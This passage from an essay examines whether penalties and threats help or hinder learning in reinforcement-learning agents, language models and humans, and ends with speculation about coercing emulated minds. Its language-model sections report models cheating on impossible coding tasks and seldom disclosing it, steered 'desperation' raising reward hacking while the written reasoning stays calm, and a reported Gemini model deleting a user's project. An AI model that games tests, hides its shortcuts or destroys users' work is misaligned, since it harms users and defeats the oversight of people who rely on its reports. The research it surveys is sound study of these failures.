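In some tasks, penalties make agents explore more. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) describes a 1993 comparison by Koenig and Simmons of two ways to teach an agent to reach a goal. One gave the agent a point at the goal and nothing before it. The other took away a point for every step until the agent got there. With the reward, learning time could grow exponentially with the number of possible positions, but with the penalty it grew at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of positions, so doubling the positions would quadruple that limit. The 2022 paper repeated the comparison on a line of 60 positions, and the agent again learned faster with the penalty.

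The penalty helps because of what the agent expects at the start. Suppose that it begins by valuing every action at 0, and that γ is 0.95. After it tries an action that costs 1 point, its estimate for that action moves towards

−1 + (0.95 × 0) = −1.

Untried actions still have an estimated value of 0, so they now look better than those the agent has tried, and it tries one of them next. If the only reward is at the goal, every estimate stays at 0 until the agent reaches the goal by chance.

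If the agent began by valuing every action at −30, the same penalty would discourage exploration instead of encouraging it. The estimate for the action it tried would move towards −1 + (0.95 × −30) = −29.5, which is better than −30, so the agent would keep repeating that action. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on whether the agent's initial estimates are too high or too low. This fits what happened on the island, where early failures left the agent with low estimates for every square.

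A penalty's effect also depends on whether the agent can avoid it by doing nothing new. In MysteryPath, the agent could wander over familiar squares without penalty. When every step loses a point, the agent loses as much by waiting as by searching. Caplan's quotas resemble the second case, because ems that did nothing would miss them. His ems might therefore not become idle, though they might still settle for any familiar method that met the quota.

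Results from the MountainCar benchmark give some support to the idea that step penalties help. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth until it has enough momentum to climb out of a valley. When the only reward was a point for reaching the top, and the valley was unusually deep, Zhou and colleagues found that the agent had trouble finding the top at all. Periodically resetting it to the start helped. When the agent lost a point at each step, the resets no longer helped, and the researchers concluded that exploration had stopped being the main difficulty. However, they designed the experiment to test the resets and tuned the training separately for each kind of reward, so it does not measure how much the penalty itself sped up learning.

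Penalties for specific mistakes can also help if the agent still has a good reason to act. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World* (2025), a penalty for unrealistic collisions made a robot learn faster at first. Without the penalty, the robot eventually learned to play in the same way and reached the same score, but only after about two million attempts.

Some designers expect large penalties to make a learner freeze, so they try to prevent it. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a robot car earned 500 points for getting out of a dead end and lost 500 for a crash or 100 for a minor collision. It also earned a small amount for moving and turning, so that standing still was never the highest-scoring option.

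### Learning only from wrong answers

Penalties can improve a language model even if its right answers aren't rewarded. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with answers that a computer could check. One version of the training used only a model's right answers and made them more likely, while another used only its wrong answers and made them less likely. The second version is the "negative reinforcement" of the title, which psychologists would call punishment.

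The researchers then measured how often a model solved new problems when it had one attempt or many. With many attempts, it benefits from having a variety of approaches. These are the results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on a standard test:

| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 | Solved within 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 91.6% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
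| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Both (a standard method, PPO) | 76.6% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

Penalizing wrong answers alone worked almost as well as the standard method on a single attempt, and the model kept its original success rate over 256 attempts. Rewarding right answers alone made the model more accurate on its first attempt, but its answers became so repetitive that it solved fewer problems in 16 or 256 attempts than it had before training.

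Song and colleagues found a related problem with training that rewards only correct final answers. Their models began giving less varied answers, even to problems they had not yet solved, and eventually solved fewer of the training problems than the original models did in the same number of attempts. Bonuses for rarely tried answers and penalties for repeated ones reduced the problem.

Penalising a wrong answer shifts probability to the alternatives. Suppose that a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, and that A is wrong. If training halves the probability of A and divides the lost 0.25 between B and C in proportion to their existing probabilities, B rises to 0.45 and C to 0.30. (Under the rule that Zhu and colleagues analyse, the more likely alternative gains slightly more than its proportional share.) The model now gives B and C more often, although it has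 learned nothing about either. The penalty stops once the model stops making the mistake, so it does not keep pushing the model towards a single answer.

This helps only if the model already favours good alternatives. If the right answer is C, halving the probability of A still raises B by more than C. If the right answer is one the model gives once in a million attempts, halving A raises it to only about 1.5 in a million. Zhu and colleagues mainly used Qwen models, which were already good at mathematics, and they warn that the results may differ for other models. Performance also declined when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. Adding the right answers at a tenth of the weight prevented the decline and gave better results overall.

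## Do language models work worse under threats and signs of distress?

Unlike a penalty during training, a threat in a prompt doesn't change the language model itself, and the next conversation starts without it. Any effect the threat has on the model's work must therefore come from what the model had already learned about threats.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of mostly human writing. Anthropic points out that predicting what a person will say or do often requires knowing how they feel, because a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the assistant should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. In human writing, frightened people often panic, give up or cut corners. Although a model has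 no stress hormones, it might make the assistant do the same after a threat.

The imitation could appear as lower accuracy, cheating or distressed language, and any of these can occur without the others. A model might write distressed apologies and still get the answer right, or cheat while writing calmly. None of these would show that the model suffers, because a program that predicts human writing could produce all three without feeling anything.

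### Threats and accuracy

In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) asked four inexpensive models 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They asked each model every question ten times in each of seven tones. One of the threats was "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The neutral version added nothing to the question.

Kumar and Dobariya repeated their test a few months later in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each tone an introduction of about 20 words and told the models to reason step by step. This time, the threat was that a wrong answer would get the model wiped and permanently terminated.

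| Model | Effect of threat on accuracy, first test | Effect on accuracy, second test | Effect on length of answer, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | −2.1 points | +0.9 points | −3% |
| ChatGPT-5-nano | −11.1 points | +0.5 points | +1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.3 points | −1.6 points | +18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | −6.7 points | −1.2 points | +31% |

All four effects in the first test were statistically significant, and the drop of 11 points is large. But the models differed so much that the average effect, −4.6 points, is not clearly different from zero. If the four models are treated as a sample of all models, the 95% confidence interval is about −13 to +4. In the second test, the average effect was −0.3 points, with an interval of about −2 to +2, and each model's effect either reversed or was much smaller than in the first test.

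Something other than fear may explain the drops in the first test. Extravagant flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy by 10.4 points, more than threats did, so any long, irrelevant introduction may have distracted the model. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that ChatGPT-5-nano treated hostile messages as possible attempts to get around its safety rules, which left less of its reasoning for the question. They acknowledge that this is speculative.

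In the second test, both Gemini models also wrote much longer answers after a polite request than after the neutral introduction, which asked for a single letter and may have kept those answers short. The longer answers in this test therefore may not be comparable to the extra effort that anxious people often need to get the same score.

A user's fear seems to matter even less than a threat. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, added a short emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", to questions from six standard tests. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. On school mathematics problems, a fearful sentence at the start changed four models' accuracy by −1.3 to +0.1 points, averaging −0.4. Also paraphrasing the prompt lowered their accuracy by 3.3 points on average, so wording mattered more than emotion. On medical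 questions, the intensity of the user's fear made little difference. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where feelings are more relevant to the answer.

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested the effects of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity on one model, GPT-4o mini. Anger and insecurity changed its accuracy by about 0.1% or less, while encouragement written by people raised it by 2.2%. They ran no significance tests, so even the 2.2% gain could be due to chance.

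Rude prompts may slightly worsen performance. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared very rude prompts with neutral and very polite ones on three models, and the very rude prompts did worse in 27 of 36 comparisons. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparisons are not independent because each very rude result is counted twice, once against each of the other tones.

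In May 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them." Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested threats and offers of a tip. According to Search Engine Journal, they found that such prompts improved answers to some questions by up to 36%, but warned that the results were unpredictable.

A large gain on a few questions is weak evidence that threats improve a model's performance. Suppose a threat has no effect and a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. If a tester asks every question 25 times with the threat and 25 times without it, the model should still score at least 36 percentage points higher with the threat on one or two questions by chance.

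Averages can mislead in the same way. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on nine difficult tasks, adding encouragement or criticism such as "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." Criticism raised GPT-3.5's average score from 56.6% to 58.5%, and encouragement raised it to 60.0%. But nearly all of the gain from criticism came from one task, tracking seven objects as they changed places. The average gain on the other eight was about 0.1 points.

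These experiments give an owner no good reason to threaten a language model, but they are weak evidence that threats do much harm. They used short questions with known answers, and mostly cheap or old models. A model has more opportunities to give up or cheat in a project that lasts days.

### Permission to take a shortcut

In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) tested whether emotional messages make models cheat. He gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that were impossible under the stated rules, such as adding up a list of any length in a fixed amount of time. The model could see only some of the tests for its program. After its first attempt, it received one of eight follow-up messages. Usman searched its final answer for words that suggested honesty, such as "impossible", or a shortcut, such as "special-case".

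| Follow-up message | Honest words | Shortcut words | Passed all hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm: the rules cannot be met, so answer truthfully | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Curiosity: why is it impossible? | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encouragement: you are doing well, and honesty is right | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Shame: others solved similar problems easily | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Approval: senior leaders are watching | 0 | 0 | 9 |
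| Threat: the project ends if this fails, and only visible tests count | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Urgency: the system is down, so make it work on the visible inputs | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Pressure: a narrow shortcut is acceptable | 0 | 11 | 5 |

(Each figure is a number of runs out of 20.)

The message that Usman called "pressure" produced by far the most shortcut words, but it gives permission to cheat more than it threatens. The shame and approval messages put emotional pressure on the model without suggesting a shortcut, and neither produced any shortcut words in 40 runs. The threatening and urgent messages produced a few, but both also hinted that only the visible tests mattered. Usman concludes that open permission is a stronger trigger than stress.

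Counting words is a crude way to detect cheating. The phrases "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut" counted as signs of a shortcut, but both appeared in the pressure message, so the model's response could be scored as cheating just for repeating that message. The calm message also contained some of the words counted as signs of honesty. A better sign of cheating is a program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. This happened in three of 20 runs after the pressure message, one after the approval message and none after the others. The difference between three and zero could easily be chance.

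The last column suggests that tone may have had an effect that counting shortcut words did not detect. A program that passes all the hidden tests of an impossible task has almost certainly broken the rules, for example by using a forbidden loop. Programs passed all the tests in seven runs after the shame message and nine after the approval message, but in only one after the calm message. However, the calm message included a statement that the rules could not be met, which gave the model a reason not to write such a program. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to include that statement in every message.

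Newer and much larger models also cheat on impossible tasks. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 120 attempts, divided equally among three levels of pressure. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of them. It must therefore have cheated in at least 57% of the attempts at the lowest level of pressure, even if it cheated every time at the other two. In a separate set of 200 written dilemmas, the same model never chose the shortcut. Across three models, the model clearly told the user about the conflict between the task and its tests in only 27% of the attempts in which it cheated. A user who relied on these models to report their own shortcuts would miss most of them, whatever tone the user took.

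### Desperation inside Claude

Anthropic looked for emotion inside a model instead of in its words. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes text, its internal activity at each word, or part of a word, is a long list of numbers. The researchers chose 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, in which a character felt that emotion. They then calculated

desperation vector = average activity in desperate stories − average activity across all emotions,

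and did the same for the other 170 words. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. Changing only the dose in the message, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, made the "terrified" vector more active.

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it works:

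new activity = old activity + strength × vector.

They first steered the model while it chose between pairs of activities, and scored the activities on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model had liked two activities equally, adding the "blissful" vector to one would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and adding the "hostile" vector instead would make the model choose it about 15% of the time.

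Anthropic reports that the vectors also influence how often the model reward hacks, meaning it gets credit for a task without doing it as intended. The Decoder adds that steering towards desperation made reward hacking more common and steering towards calm made it less so. In some cases the desperate model cheated while its written reasoning stayed methodical and calm, so distressed language is an unreliable warning of cheating.

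This is stronger evidence of a cause than Usman's experiment, because steering changes the desperation without giving the model permission to cheat. But it does not show what a threat would do, because the researchers set the strength of the desperation themselves. An owner's threat might activate desperation much less, or activate something else, such as caution.

Anthropic calls these patterns "functional emotions" and says they do not imply any subjective experience. Its researchers found no lasting neural state that represents the assistant's mood. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, although the model can still draw on earlier passages. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns change Claude's output without reorganising its attention, motivation and decision speed the way emotions do in animals. If so, Claude may copy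 some of what frightened people do without the changes in attention through which fear seems to harm human thinking.

### Gemma's breakdowns

Some models produce distressed language without any threat. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models unsolvable number puzzles and rejected each attempt with a neutral message such as "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10, where 5 or more meant strong negative emotion.

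Over 70% of the eight-turn conversations with Google's Gemma 27B reached that level, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. Some replies were apologies and others were incoherent, with rows of sad faces and announcements that it was giving up. The procedure resembles the unsolvable problems in learned helplessness experiments, but it measured only what the model wrote, not how well it did on a later task, as those experiments did with their subjects.

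Learning from human writing cannot by itself explain the breakdowns, because every model in the test had done that. Before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, all three model families expressed similar amounts of distress. Afterwards, Gemma expressed more, while Qwen and OLMo expressed less. The researchers could not tell which part of Gemma's training caused the increase.

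Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win, roughly halved its frustration. Further training worked better. The researchers made 280 pairs of replies to the same puzzles, one calm and one frustrated, and trained the model to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of replies with strong negative emotion fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training seems to have changed the model's internal activity as well as its words. But when the researchers made the retrained model continue an extremely distressed reply, 38% of its continuations still showed strong negative emotion.

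The retrained model did as well as before on tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, so Gemma's abilities did not depend on its tendency to express distress. These tests did not involve repeated rejection, so they do not show whether distress had been making its work worse. There are some signs that it can. Soligo and colleagues cite reports of a Gemini model deleting a user's whole project after an apparent crisis of self-worth, and in their own tests Gemini Flash once wrote that it would stop responding to messages that only called its answers wrong. An experimenter could measure the effect by rejecting several correct answers from the original and retrained versions of Gemma, then giving both the same solvable problem and comparing how often each one solves it.

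## Is narrowing under threat a useful strategy or a flaw of biological brains?

A language model may write as if it is panicking only because it learned from human text, but that does not explain why fear narrows thinking in people. The two main explanations for this narrowing have different implications for designed minds.

On the adaptive account, narrowing is a sensible policy for any agent that has little time and a lot to lose. Such an agent should attend to the danger, rely on actions it already knows and explore less. A well-designed artificial mind would do the same, and removing the narrowing would make it worse at avoiding harm.

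According to the by-product account, the impairment comes from brain chemistry that natural selection shaped for escaping predators. Threats in examinations and offices trigger the same chemistry, although people there need to think rather than flee. If this is right, a mind without that chemistry could take a threat just as seriously and still think clearly.

If the adaptive account is right, narrowing should be strongest when danger is close and fade when there is time to plan. It should also do little harm when the task is to escape, because escaping requires attention to the danger. If the by-product account is right, narrowing should also appear where it is useless, and a drug should be able to block it in someone who still recognises the threat.

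### Distant danger and close danger

The psychologists Fanselow and Lester divided an animal's response to predators into four stages, which Mobbs, Hagan and colleagues (2015) describe in *The ecology of human fear*.

| Stage | Situation | What a rodent typically does |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | It is safe in its nest | Carries on as normal |
| Pre-encounter | It is looking for food where there might be predators | Becomes more watchful |
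| Post-encounter | It has noticed a predator that is not yet chasing it | Freezes |
| Circa-strike | The predator is attacking | Flees or fights |

Each response suits its stage of the threat. Freezing, for example, makes an animal harder to see and lets it gather information, but it doesn't help once the predator starts chasing.

Exploring less also makes sense when there are predators about. Mobbs and colleagues give a formula by the ecologists Lima and Dill:

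risk of being killed = 1 − exp(−α × d × T),

where α is how often the animal meets a predator, d is the chance that a meeting kills it, and T is the time it spends exposed. Suppose that an animal meets a predator once every ten hours on average, and that one meeting in five is fatal. Five hours outside carry a 9.5% risk of death, and two and a half hours carry a 4.9% risk. Voles behave as if they follow this rule. In *Among-individual differences in foraging modulate resource exploitation under perceived predation risk*, voles that perceived more risk came out later, spent less time foraging and moved between patches of food less often.

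Distant threats give an animal time to plan, while close ones leave it with a few reflexive, short-sighted actions, according to *Space, Time, and Fear* (2020). In *How cognitive and reactive fear circuits optimize escape decisions in humans* (2018), Qi, Hassabis and colleagues tested this with 28 people who had to escape from a predator on a screen. Participants earned more money the longer they waited, but got an electric shock if the predator caught them. When they had plenty of time, they fled earlier if the shock would be stronger, but the strength of the shock made no difference when the predator attacked early and they had to react quickly. Brain scans showed more activity in a part of the midbrain during quick escapes, and more in the hippocampus and parts of the prefrontal cortex during slow ones.

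An employee threatened with dismissal at the end of the year faces a distant danger. If narrowing is adaptive, the employee should still be able to plan freely during most of the year. The finding that medical students had trouble switching between rules after four weeks of preparing for an exam is some evidence against this, though there were only 20 of these students. People can also make a distant danger feel close by imagining it. Mobbs and colleagues speculate that this ability to think about future threats makes humans vulnerable to mental illness.

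### The smoke-detector argument

A good alarm should often go off when nothing is wrong. Nesse (2018) explains why in *The smoke detector principle*. Suppose that responding to a possible danger always costs 1, that it gives complete protection, and that ignoring a real danger costs 100. If p is the probability that the danger is real, ignoring it costs 100p on average. Responding is therefore better whenever

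1 < 100p, or p > 1%.

In Nesse's example, running away from a noise costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, which gives the same threshold. He concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises exactly at the threshold. If half the noises that made an animal run had a 1% chance of being a lion and the other half had a 21% chance, 89% of its alarms would be false. This doesn't change Nesse's main point that an animal can be wrong most of the time and still be following the best rule.

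The same arithmetic shows how a good alarm can misfire in an office. Suppose a programmer gets a curt message from her manager, and there is a 5% chance it means serious trouble, which would again do her 100 units of harm if she ignored it. Responding now does 20 units of harm, because she loses an hour of concentration. She should respond only if the chance of trouble is above 20%, but her body still reacts at 1%. Her reaction does 20 units of harm and prevents an average of 5. Her threshold suited her ancestors but doesn't suit her situation, so in this case both accounts are partly true.

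Very severe penalties would disrupt the work of even a mind whose threat responses were perfectly calibrated. If missing a danger is 10,000 times as bad as checking for it, checking is worthwhile whenever the danger is more than 0.01% likely. One of Caplan's ems, facing torture for a missed quota, would therefore have good reason to keep stopping work to rule out remote possibilities. Better brain chemistry would not help, because this caution would be the em's best policy, as it can be for an artificial agent that faces a large penalty. Nesse points out that false alarms can become rarer without any loss of safety when real dangers are easier to tell from harmless events, so better information would help.

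### Blocking the stress signal

The by-product account predicts that a drug could remove the impairment while the threat remains. Arnsten's work on noradrenaline in the prefrontal cortex suggests trying beta-blockers, which stop noradrenaline from acting on some of its receptors.

In 2007 Alexander, Beversdorf and colleagues reported a small experiment in which social stress made people worse at problems that needed flexible thinking. The beta-blocker propranolol prevented this impairment.

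Schwabe, Höffken and colleagues (2011) ran a larger experiment, reported in *Preventing the Stress-Induced Shift from Goal-Directed to Habit Action*. They gave 80 people either 40 milligrams of propranolol or a placebo. About 40 minutes later, half of each group held a hand in icy water and the rest used warm water. Everyone then took the test of habit from Schwabe and Wolf's earlier experiments, with symbols that stood for chocolate milk and orange juice. The researchers excluded ten people who disliked the drinks, leaving 17 or 18 in each of the four groups.

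Stressed people who had taken the placebo kept choosing the symbol for the food they had just eaten, as if out of habit. Stressed people who had taken propranolol did not, and neither did the unstressed groups. Propranolol did not change the rise in cortisol or how painful, stressful and unpleasant people found the icy water.

This result calls for caution because the larger but inconclusive replications by Smeets and colleagues did not find the shift towards habit that propranolol is supposed to prevent. In the propranolol experiment, the learning began 25 minutes after people took their hands out of the water, so the result shows that a drug can block an after-effect of stress, but not that it would work during a threat.

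Experiments on monkeys support the chemical explanation more directly. *Key Roles of CACNA1C/Cav1.2 and CALB1/Calbindin in Prefrontal Neurons* reports that a drug that produces mild stress made six macaques less accurate on a test of spatial working memory, and that the beta-blocker betaxolol protected them against this effect. But the monkeys faced no real threat, so they had nothing to respond to.

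Noradrenaline alone may not be enough to cause the impairment. In *(Lack of) Effects of noradrenergic stimulation on human working memory performance*, stimulating the noradrenaline system did not affect people's performance on the n-back task. Schwabe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on habit after taking cortisol together with a drug that raises noradrenaline, but not after taking either one alone.

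If a drug removes an impairment while a person still responds to the threat, the impairment is not a necessary part of responding. It could still have been useful to our ancestors, and blocking the signal that causes it may have other harmful effects. In *Neurophysiological contributors to advantageous risk-taking*, people who took propranolol earned about 10% fewer points in a game of risk than those who took a placebo (338 compared with 374). *Inferior frontal gyrus preserves working memory and emotional learning* found that propranolol had no effect on working memory in people who were not under stress, and cites earlier experiments in which it helped, harmed or had no effect. Nesse draws a comparison with drugs that suppress coughing, which are usually safe because most coughs are stronger than they need to be. But suppressing too much coughing after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

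### Attention, exploration and working memory

Narrowing under threat has several components, and each account may be right about some of them.

Watching the danger is the easiest to defend as a strategy, because any agent with limited attention has to take some of it away from its work to keep track of a predator. But people also do this when it doesn't help them. Sporrer, Brookes and colleagues (2023), in *Functional sophistication in human escape*, had people pick fruit in virtual reality while animals attacked them. In one part, 30 people first learned that an invisible shield would protect them from anything. When a panther first attacked, they ran to a shelter only 3% of the time, compared with 80% without the shield, even though it could reach them in as little as a second and a half. But behind the shield they still looked around much more than when there was no panther, and picked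 fruit about 27% more slowly.

The decision to run was therefore flexible, while looking around and slowing down were partly automatic. Some of this caution may have been reasonable, because nobody had yet seen the shield stop a panther. If it was an error, the same kind of error would matter at work, because a worker who knew she was safe would still lose a quarter of her output whenever a threat appeared.

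The evidence on exploration is more mixed. *Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making* (Lenow, Constantino and colleagues, 2017) found that stressed people stayed too long with options they already knew, as the adaptive account predicts. But of the six studies of anxiety found by a 2024 review, *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, three linked anxiety to more exploration and three to less. The difference seemed to depend on the task.

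Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024), in *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, tested how people make decisions when the task is itself an escape. A hundred people in virtual reality chose one of four doors in each of 100 rooms. Two of the doors offered larger immediate gains but bigger losses over time. Half were escaping from a collapsing building, where each door took them closer to the danger or further from it, and the other half were only leaving an office.

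People in the collapsing building chose the better doors about 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the others (d = −0.47). Based on a computer model of their choices, they seemed to pay more attention to immediate gains and switch doors more often.

This counts against the adaptive account because fear hurt performance even though the danger and the task needed the same attention, and because it made people switch more instead of relying on what they knew. A defender could reply that immediate gains matter more to someone who may soon die. The threatening version was also darker and had unpleasant noises, which may have distracted people.

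Another possible reply is that a new danger can call for more exploration. *Safety out of control* argues this for animals that do not yet know how to stop something unpleasant, and adds that an animal that explores too little may never correct a false belief. The argument is reasonable, but it lets the adaptive account explain both more exploration and less. To test it, researchers would have to predict beforehand whether exploration will increase or decrease. For example, they could teach some people a reliable escape and leave others to find one.

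Loss of working memory capacity is the hardest component to justify as a strategy. An animal under attack may need to remember where the predator went and which escape route is blocked, so it would do better to use its working memory for the danger than to have less of it. Some of the capacity that seems lost may be redirected in this way, as when worry takes up memory that a task needs. If so, frightened people should remember more about the danger than calm people do, whereas if capacity is lost, they should remember less about everything.

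Existing results do not settle this question. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* reports that threat of shock does not reduce how many digits people can repeat, although it impairs performance on the n-back task. In *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval*, a 2017 experiment with 86 people, threat improved memory for positions, the opposite of what Vytal and colleagues had found. *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that stress impaired ways of choosing that depend on working memory but left simpler ones intact, which either account could explain. The monkey experiment is the best reason to think that some capacity really is lost and that a different kind of mind need not lose it.

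### Motivation without pain

The designer of an artificial mind might be able to keep the information in a penalty and drop the distress. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux offers some biological support for this in *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (2022). He argues that the brain circuits that detect danger and start a defence are not the source of conscious fear, which he attributes to the thinking parts of the cortex. If he is right, the defence does not require the feeling, but he presents his view as contrary to the usual one.

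Bostrom suggested that advanced agents might use an explicit utility function instead of pleasure and pain. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. For example, a quick way of writing a program might have a 20% chance of causing a fault that lowers utility by 50, while a careful way avoids the fault but takes extra time, which lowers utility by 8. The quick way lowers utility by 10 on average, so the agent chooses the careful way, taking the fault fully into account without dreading it.

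One objection is that a designer has to choose the numbers and may leave out a kind of harm. The agent would then cause that harm whenever it was convenient, without any unease that might make it stop and ask. Another is that no agent has time to evaluate every outcome, so it would need shortcuts that give urgent dangers priority, and those might bring back some of the narrowing. It would also be hard to give a utility function to an em, which is valuable to its owner because it thinks like a human. Bostrom expected agents with utility functions in the long run, after the era of emulations. He also worried that competition could produce workers who were not conscious at all, and so felt neither pain nor joy, which might remove almost all value from the future.

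The philosopher David Pearce proposes "information-sensitive gradients of well-being", in which a mind always feels good but feels less good when something goes wrong. On a scale where anything below zero is suffering, a mistake might lower an ordinary worker's mood from 2 to −3. In Pearce's version, it might lower the worker's mood from 9 to 4. Both drops are 5 points, so they can carry the same information. This resembles adding a constant to all of an artificial agent's rewards, which leaves its best policy unchanged if the task never ends.

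A mind might not experience the new scale as Pearce intends. Someone used to 9 might find 4 miserable, in which case the designer would only have changed the labels. However, some people are cheerful nearly all the time and still respond to setbacks.

A second objection is that a small loss of pleasure may not be urgent enough. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, and *The risks of unconcern* argues that low sensitivity to threat can have bad consequences more generally. But people who feel no pain lack its information as well as its unpleasantness, so they are a poor test of a proposal to keep the information. It is harder to settle why pain is disruptive. If it interrupts thought because it is unpleasant, Pearce's workers should think more clearly than frightened ones. But if any sudden, large change in feeling interrupts thought, a fall from 9 to 4 would distract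 them just as much.

### Making fear cheaper to use

Research on preventing fear from impairing work could help a cruel owner of an em as well as a kind one. Suppose a threat makes an em do 10% more work but lowers the value of each unit of work by 15%. The total value of its output falls to 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 of its previous level, so the owner has a practical reason not to use the threat. If an engineer then prevents the loss of quality, the same threat raises the total value by 10%.

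The engineer could protect the em's thinking without making it feel any better. In the experiment by Schwabe and colleagues, propranolol appeared to protect people's flexibility, though they found the icy water just as unpleasant. The digital equivalent might produce a worker who is terrified but thinks clearly. The owners Bostrom describes would not object, because they choose moods only for their effect on output.

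An owner who could edit a mind so precisely might also be able to make it eager to work, and get the extra 10% without any threat. If eagerness raised output as much as terror did and was as easy to create, an owner who cared only about output would have no reason to prefer either. Whether the em suffered would then depend on the law, or on whether its owner cared about anything besides output.
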